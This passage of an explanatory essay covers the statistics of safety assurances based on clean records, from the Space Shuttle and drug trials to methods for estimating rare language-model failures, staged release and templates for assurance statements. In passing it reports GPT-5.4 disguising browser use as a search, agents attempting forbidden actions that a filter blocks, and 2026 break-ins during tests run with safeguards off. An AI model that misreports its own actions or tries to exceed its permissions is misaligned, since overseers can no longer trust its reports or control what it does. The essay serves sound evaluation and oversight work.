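ICH E1 itself gives 3 percent as the upper limit on the rate of serious harm when 100 patients take a drug for a year without any, so its readers should not mistake that result for proof that the drug is harmless. It asks for larger or longer trials when there is a particular reason for concern, such as a harm that appears late or a drug with only a small benefit. These trial sizes are a compromise, because excluding a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would take about 30,000 patients. Regulators accept that they will usually discover such rare harms after approval. They can do this because doctors keep reporting side effects and the drug can be withdrawn before it has harmed a large share of its users.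 If a single failure of an AI system could cause a catastrophe, withdrawing the system after that failure would be too late.

The table puts the three assurances side by side.

| | Space Shuttle | American reactors | RotaShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | No significant increase in bowel blockages |
| Record | 24 flights, no losses | About 200 reactor-years, no core melts | 5 cases in 10,054 vaccinated infants, 1 in 4,633 others |
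| 95% upper bound | 1 in 8.5 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 957, if the vaccine caused all five |
| Outcome | Lost on the 25th flight, and again in 2003 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Withdrawn, 1999 |
| Later estimate | 1 in 9 to 1 in 12 for early flights, 1 in 68 overall | 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 5,000 worldwide | 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 9,474 |

In every case the later estimate was below the upper bound, although before Challenger a bound of 12 percent would have seemed absurdly pessimistic to most people. The sampling calculations were sound, but the assurances went further than the calculations justified.

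An assessor can measure this gap by dividing the upper bound by the claimed rate. The ratio is about 12,000 for the Shuttle and 300 for the reactors. For Tesla's 380,000 miles, it would be about 740 for a claim to match human drivers on deaths. A claim with a high ratio may still be true, but the higher the ratio, the more the claim depends on engineering arguments or other evidence, which the assessor should then examine closely.

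### Why clean records persuade

Capable and well-informed people made all three assurances. Psychologists and sociologists have tried to explain why a run of successes is so convincing.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students a series of simple gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which showed one random outcome when pressed. They could press each button as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

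In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the probabilities, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. In other problems, where the rare outcome was a large win, the students who learned from experience were less likely than the others to pursue it. In both cases, they acted as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities warranted.

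Much of this was due to small samples. The students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. The students also gave more weight to later draws than to earlier ones, which made their samples effectively even smaller.

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that sampling error explains nearly all of the result, so people may weigh what they see sensibly. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found an average gap of about 10 percentage points between the two ways of learning, and about twice that when one option was certain. Either explanation is a reason to distrust short safety records. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials will be missing from nearly everyone's experience, however sensibly they weigh it. The students who read the probabilities did better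 because they read about the loss they had not seen. Printing the upper bound on the failure rate next to a clean record similarly alerts readers to failures that may not have appeared yet.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that near misses often reinforce overconfidence, even though they show people a danger without the disaster. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

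In another experiment, participants drove a simulated rover across Mars and learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely. Such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of this group chose to keep driving, compared with 13 percent of the others, as Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

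Some of that difference could be reasonable. A rover with a 40 percent chance of losing its wheels in each storm has only about an 8 percent chance of surviving five storms, so if it does survive them, perhaps the 40 percent was too high. But both groups said they accepted the 40 percent figure. The people who knew about the earlier escapes had become more comfortable with the risk without lowering their estimate of it. Participants in these studies included NASA staff and contractors as well as students, though a game has lower stakes than a launch.

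The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how the same thing can happen to a whole organisation. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied NASA's documents and interviewed people involved in the booster programme. When the boosters' seals first showed damage, engineers analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and recorded their reasons. The next case of damage then looked normal, because an approved analysis already covered it. When slightly worse damage appeared, they again widened the limit of what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

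Feynman suspected that managers exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability, perhaps to keep money coming from Congress. Vaughan disagreed and found that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed their own analyses. If Vaughan is right, honesty and good procedures do not prevent this kind of mistake, and an outside assessor can't rule it out by finding that everyone acted in good faith. The Columbia accident investigators supported Vaughan's view when they found that NASA had similarly come to treat foam strikes as a routine maintenance issue.

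Vaughan's account is a reconstruction of one organisation after a disaster, and organisations also widen limits for good reasons, since engineers often learn that an anomaly is harmless. Feynman's test was whether they understood its cause. NASA could not explain why some flights had seal damage and others had none, and it predicted erosion from a curve even though some data points were twice as high as the curve. An AI developer could apply the same test to a monitoring alert, such as the one in June 2026 after which OpenAI let its cyber tests continue. The developer would have to understand what caused the alert, rather than rely on similar alerts having been harmless.

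### The assurances that nobody remembers

All three cases, including Challenger and Cruise's million miles, are famous because the assurance failed. An assessor who concluded from them that short records usually mislead would have no better support than the Shuttle managers had for their confidence, because the cases were chosen by their outcomes.

Many assurances based on short records have held. In 1995 American regulators let the Boeing 777 fly routes up to three hours from the nearest airport, at one-engine speed, from its first day in service. Airlines had previously earned that permission through years of operation. The evidence included ground tests and about 1,000 test flights. Even 1,000 flawless flights would leave a failure rate of 1 in 334 possible, but Boeing also had other evidence, including decades of experience with jet engines. Since then, no 777 is known to have crashed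 because its engines failed far from an airport. Waymo's early finding of fewer injury crashes has also held up as its mileage has grown nearly fivefold.

The vaccines that replaced RotaShield are the closest comparison. Their makers tested RotaTeq and Rotarix in separate trials of more than 60,000 infants each, and neither trial found more bowel blockages after vaccination than after placebo. Later monitoring of many more infants suggested that these vaccines do cause the blockage, in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. The trials excluded a risk like RotaShield's, as they were designed to, but had too few infants to detect a risk several times lower. Regulators judged this lower risk to be far smaller than the vaccines' benefit.

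Lists of successes and lists of failures are both selective, so a fairer test follows every assurance in some group. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) comes close to this by following the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of nearly 12 years, manufacturers withdrew 3 of them (1.4 percent) for safety reasons. In all, 71 (32 percent) had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning on the label or a public safety notice. Approval therefore rarely failed as an assurance that a drug should be on the market, but quite often failed as an assurance that doctors knew its serious risks.

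New rockets did much worse. Benjamin and colleagues list 19 launch systems that entered service from 1957 onwards, apparently chosen without regard to performance. Of the 15 that had flown at least five times by the end of 1999, 11 succeeded on their first launch. Nine of those 11 then failed at least once in their next four. Given a single success, Laplace's formula would have put the chance of failing at least once in those four at two in three, or about seven of the 11 systems, which was roughly right but slightly optimistic.

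Only two of the 15 systems, the Shuttle and the Ukrainian Zenit, had no failures in their first five launches. By 1999 the Shuttle had failed once in its next 89 launches and the Zenit five times in its next 25. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first five launches alone. Across all 19 systems, 28 percent of launches failed among each system's first five, compared with 7 percent of all launches, largely because engineers fixed the cause of each failure. A new system's risk may therefore be well above the long-run average for its type, even when later versions become quite safe.

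We can't learn from drugs or rockets how often assurances about AI hold. To find out, researchers would need to collect assurances when developers make them, before anyone knows the outcome. They could take every model release over several years from every developer above a certain size, including releases that drew little attention. For each assurance, they would record the harm it concerns, the period it covers, the amount of use, the evidence offered and a probability. If a developer wrote only "very low", researchers would have to ask before release what number the developer meant.

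The researchers would then have to look equally hard for failures in every system. Otherwise a developer that searches its old test logs, as Anthropic did in 2026, would appear less reliable than one that never looks. They would also have to decide how to treat a system that its developer repaired or withdrew after a near miss. Counting it as a success would credit the assurance with safety that came from the repair or withdrawal. A model released last month has had little time to fail, so they should weight it by how much it has been used.

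The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose developers issue 100 assurances, each putting the risk of failure at 1 percent or less. If they are right and the failures are independent, the chance of four or more failures is less than 2 percent, so four failures would be good evidence of overconfidence. If the true risk were 5 percent, the chance of at least four failures would be about three in four. Checking claims of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 assurances without a failure, which is more than the leading developers are likely to issue in many years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by also asking developers to forecast more common events, such as how many serious incidents a model will have in its first six months. If a developer got those forecasts badly wrong, there would be little reason to trust its estimates for rarer events, though getting them right would not prove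 that it can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

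## Getting and stating stronger evidence

A count of failures doesn't show how close each trial came to failing. If one model never complies with a dangerous request and another complies once in 200 tries, both will probably pass a test that makes the request once. Evaluators can measure such differences, and they can deliberately make rare failures more common rather than only wait for them to occur.

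### Forecasting from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the chance that each query in a test produces a harmful answer. They then extend the trend in the ten highest chances to far more queries than they tested.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries typically has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone sends it, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −3 to −2. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

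| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, those values follow a pattern named after Emil Gumbel. If S is the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is above p, then under this pattern ln S is nearly a straight line when plotted against −ln(−ln p), at least for the highest values of p.

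Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, without waiting for it to appear. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, this fell to 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

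A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean record of 900 queries gives no forecast of the worst query. The larger problem is that the method assumes users will send the same mix of queries as the test, and that attackers won't adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low in all eleven models they tested.

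A straight-line forecast from test results can underestimate the risk in deployment. Risk may climb faster among rare prompts than the line predicts, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt altogether. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a model had to guard a password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The models in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the training would work on the largest models.

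### Making failures common and correcting for it

An evaluator can also test difficult conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weight the results to correct for this. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The weight for each result is its conditions' share of real use divided by their share of the test.

Suppose a drone meets strong gusts on one flight in 1,000. A tester simulates 1,000 flights, half of them in strong gusts.

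| Weather | Share of real flights | Share of test flights | Weight | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong gusts | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 30 |
| Anything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

The estimated crash rate is (30 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 1,000, or about 1 in 17,000 flights. With an ordinary sample of 1,000 flights, the tester would have had only about a 6 percent chance of seeing any crash.

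But the estimate is fragile, because one crash in ordinary weather would have raised it 34-fold. Even after 500 flights without a crash, ordinary weather could still have a crash rate of 0.6 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the overall rate is also about 0.6 percent, a hundred times the estimate. Importance sampling helps testers measure the dangers they already suspect, but it does little to rule out others.

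DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a version for vehicles, drones and robots. A statistical model predicts where the border between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and testers concentrate on conditions near that border. They still run some tests in ordinary conditions in case the prediction is wrong. In trials on adaptive cruise control and a quadrotor drone, this gave tighter upper bounds than ordinary sampling. DNV acknowledges that such a bound depends on a realistic simulator and on knowing how often each condition occurs.

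*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling, down to about one in a billion. It tests them on small models and outputs of a single token (a word or part of a word). One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the chosen output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs this search often finds no such input, so the estimate is zero. That zero is no more trustworthy than the "0 percent, plus or minus 0" that the usual error-bar formula gives for a record with no failures.

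Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work with larger models and full answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity, collect harmful answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer with probability 1 in 100 and the original gives it with probability 1 in a million, that answer counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

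Angell and colleagues also found that a single try per request reveals little. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 random tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. They also tested 25 innocent rewordings of a request about spreading xenophobia, and the worst one raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent.

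The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and a second AI model to judge the answers. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful answer the original might give. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples, so they couldn't confirm figures as low as one in a million. A related proposal, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, measures failures in blended models that fail often and extrapolates to the original. It relies on an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

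Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests of this kind, with the usual safeguards switched off.

### Proving part of a system safe

Most of the uncertainty about the drone came from ordinary weather, where nothing had gone wrong. If engineers could prove that it never crashes in ordinary weather, only the gusty flights would matter, and the upper bound on its crash rate would drop from 0.6 percent to about 0.008 percent.

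*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof and sampling in this way for computer programs. In one example, a safety monitor handles all inputs below 50 with the same simple step. An automated logic solver proves that step correct, which covers 99.4 percent of the inputs the program is expected to receive, so the tester samples only from the rest.

If w is the share of use that nobody has proved safe and p is the highest tolerable failure rate, the number of clean runs needed is about 3w/p. For a target of one failure in a billion runs, this gives:

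| Share of use not proved safe | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| All of it | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | None |

These savings were calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes engineers know exactly how often each input occurs. If the unproved inputs turn out to make up 1 in 1,000 runs instead of 1 in a million, the 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate of only one in a million.

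Ray and Thakkar analysed 126 small programs from a software-verification competition and found the exact failure rate for 59 of them. The competition set had 601 programs, but their tool couldn't handle many of the others or took too long. Engineers have no comparable way to prove that a large language model answers most requests safely, but they can sometimes prove things about the ordinary software around it. If a payment program provably blocks every transfer above $1,000 without a person's approval, evaluators can concentrate on smaller transfers and on ways of tricking the person.

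### Counting near misses

Where proof isn't possible, a developer may be able to split a rare failure into steps that are common enough to measure. Suppose AI agents complete 100,000 independent sessions. In 40 of them, an agent attempts a forbidden action and a filter blocks it. These are near misses, because a serious failure needs both an attempt and a lapse by the filter:

rate of serious failures = rate of attempts × chance that the filter lets one through

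After 40 blocked attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on the filter's failure rate is 7.2 percent. Multiplying that by the rate of attempts, 40 in 100,000 sessions, gives about 3 failures in 100,000 sessions, which is also what the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean sessions. Counting the damaged seals on the Space Shuttle also left the bound almost unchanged. Counting near misses shows engineers where to look, but it doesn't by itself support a lower failure rate.

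Staff can tighten the bound by testing the second step separately. If they recreate such attempts 3,000 times and the filter blocks every one, the bound on the overall rate falls to about 1 in 1.5 million, even after allowing for error in both steps. This assumes the recreated attempts are as hard to block as the real ones. The bound also leaves out attempts that the filter failed to recognise and nobody noticed, since these aren't among the 40. A rise in reported near misses may only mean that monitoring has improved, so staff shouldn't treat every increase as bad news or be given a reason to keep the count low.

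*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) automates a search through milder events to estimate the probability of severe ones. A program sends a model random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and generates variations that do at least as badly. It then keeps the worst of those and repeats the process. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final set counts as severe, the estimated probability of a severe result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

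They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers that waste computing power. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution, so they call the results "controlled reference measures", which can compare models but don't predict rates in real use. The search also needs milder results to guide it toward extreme ones, and a model that behaves perfectly until it meets one particular trigger would give none.

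Parulekar and Liu apply a similar search to a model's internal activity. Their method was usually more accurate than an older one when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to guess too high. That bias may be worth accepting when the potential harm is catastrophic.

### Trying the test on a model with the fault

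A test may find nothing because the model has no fault or because the test is too weak to find one. Evaluators can tell which by running the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Planting failures in a log checks whether reviewers are paying attention, not whether the test can trigger the fault.

If a red team tests ten models trained to have the fault and finds it in all ten, the 95 percent lower bound on the team's success rate is 74 percent. If the true rate is at least that high and models without the fault never set off the test, a clean result on a new model cuts the odds that it has the fault by a factor of at least 3.9. If the team had tested only one faulty model and found the fault, the lower bound would be 5 percent, and a clean result at that bound would barely change the odds.

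The team should also try the attack on acceptable models, because a high success rate against dangerous models doesn't show that an attack is a good test. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns in a row with this attack are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign with an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones.

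According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on these models. The unsafe versions that Angell and colleagues made might also serve as controls. The main weakness of such controls is that a deliberately trained fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so the measured success rate could be too high.

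### Releasing a system in stages

Some problems appear only when real people use a system, but developers can catch others before release. Nubank, a digital bank, first tests new versions of its customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 conversations took under ten minutes and exposed errors in how the agents used their tools. The simulation also made up the tools' results, so it could not reveal faults in the bank's real systems.

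*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. After release, it repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

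The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates hadn't changed since the previous model. They did better where rates had changed by at least half, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

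The developer can then release the system to a small group and widen access only if the results are good. The table assumes independent sessions, tenfold growth at each stage and no failures so far.

| Stage | Sessions in this stage | 95% upper bound before it starts | Failures in this stage if the rate equals the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 1,000 | None | – |
| Invited users | 10,000 | 1 in 333 | 30 |
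| One region | 100,000 | 1 in 3,700 | 27 |
| Everyone | 1 million | 1 in 37,000 | 27 |

The bound becomes ten times tighter at each stage, but exposure also grows tenfold, so each new stage could still bring nearly 30 failures. If each stage only doubled the total exposure, it could bring about 3. Slower growth limits the damage at each stage but lengthens the release. A developer can choose the pace by deciding how many failures of a given kind would be tolerable in one stage.

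Staged release works only if it can be halted, so the developer should write down the conditions for stopping in advance, such as one severe failure, more near misses than forecast, or a breakdown in monitoring, and name someone with the authority to stop. A sequential test can set limits that staff may check continuously. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the query with the highest chance of a harmful answer, which could give a warning before any harm occurs. A rule that testing stops until someone has explained an alert would have required OpenAI to halt its cyber tests in June 2026.

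Staged release doesn't work for delayed or irreversible harms, so the evidence about them has to come before release. If a harm takes four weeks to appear and use grows tenfold every week, use will have grown 10,000-fold by the time the first cases appear. A developer can restore an older chatbot within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but can't recall published model weights or instructions for a weapon. Evidence before release is also needed for deliberate misuse, because attackers may be missing from the early stages, either because the developer chose the users or because the attackers prefer to wait.

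### Writing a defensible assurance

Suppose a company says of its customer-service chatbot: "Extensive testing found no leaks of customer data." A reader can't tell what counted as a leak, how many there could have been, or whether anyone would have noticed. With invented figures, a usable record of the same test might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event | The chatbot shows one customer's personal data to another |
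| Trial | One simulated support session |
| Number of trials | 6,000, fixed in advance |
| Failures | 0 |
| Dependence | 1,200 scenarios with five sessions each; correlation of 0.2 within scenarios, measured on an older version that leaked |
| Detection | Reviewers caught all of 100 planted leaks |
| 95% upper bound | 1 leak in 1,100 sessions, after allowing for dependence and missed leaks |
| Range of conditions | Ordinary requests in English, without deliberate attacks |
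| Expiry | Any change to the model, its instructions or its access to data, and in any case after six months |

The company could then write:

> In 6,000 simulated support sessions in English, we found no case in which the chatbot showed one customer's personal data to another. After allowing for repeated scenarios and missed leaks, we put the 95 percent upper bound at one leak in 1,100 similar sessions. We did not test deliberate attacks. This statement expires after six months, or sooner if we change the chatbot or the data it can reach.

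This statement is less comforting than the original but more useful, because readers can work out what it implies for deployment. If the chatbot will handle 200,000 sessions a month, they can calculate that the test does not rule out about 180 leaks a month. The company may have good reasons to expect far fewer, but it now has to give them.

The reader also needs to know how much evidence the decision requires, which Kaur derives from the harm a mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds of danger should fall to 1 to 100 before release. If the odds start even and the alternative is a model that fails half as often as the dangerous one, this takes 915 clean prompts when the dangerous model fails once in 100 prompts, and 92,097 when it fails once in 10,000.

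Kaur proposes a longer template with 22 entries for each kind of harm and argues that laboratories already hold the necessary data. That argument seems too optimistic, because Kaur also says that it is hard to measure how often a test flags an acceptable model, and few laboratories will have compared their prompts with every kind of real use. The shorter record above takes less work. Most of its entries only require writing down what the testers did, though dependence and detection may need separate experiments. For a minor harm, a company could reasonably skip those experiments and say that it has not measured either.

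Publishing a list of untested conditions may also help attackers, so a company may need to give some details only to a regulator or auditor. A company that publishes an upper bound may look less safe than a competitor that publishes nothing, so regulators have a reason to ask every company to publish one.

A more serious worry is that people will remember "1 in 1,100" and forget the conditions. The figure also doesn't account for the chance that the simulated sessions were unlike real ones. It helps to round the figure and show how much it changes under another assumption. For example, if all five sessions in a scenario always gave the same result, the 6,000 sessions would count as only 1,200 trials, and the bound would be about 1 in 400 even if reviewers never missed a leak. Vague wording such as "extensive testing" doesn't avoid the problem, because readers will imagine their own failure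 rate and nobody can later check whether the company was right.

Developers should not give such a number for a harm that may be too rare for any feasible test to detect. They should instead say that tests may be unable to detect it, as Kaur recommends, and name the other evidence that the decision relies on.
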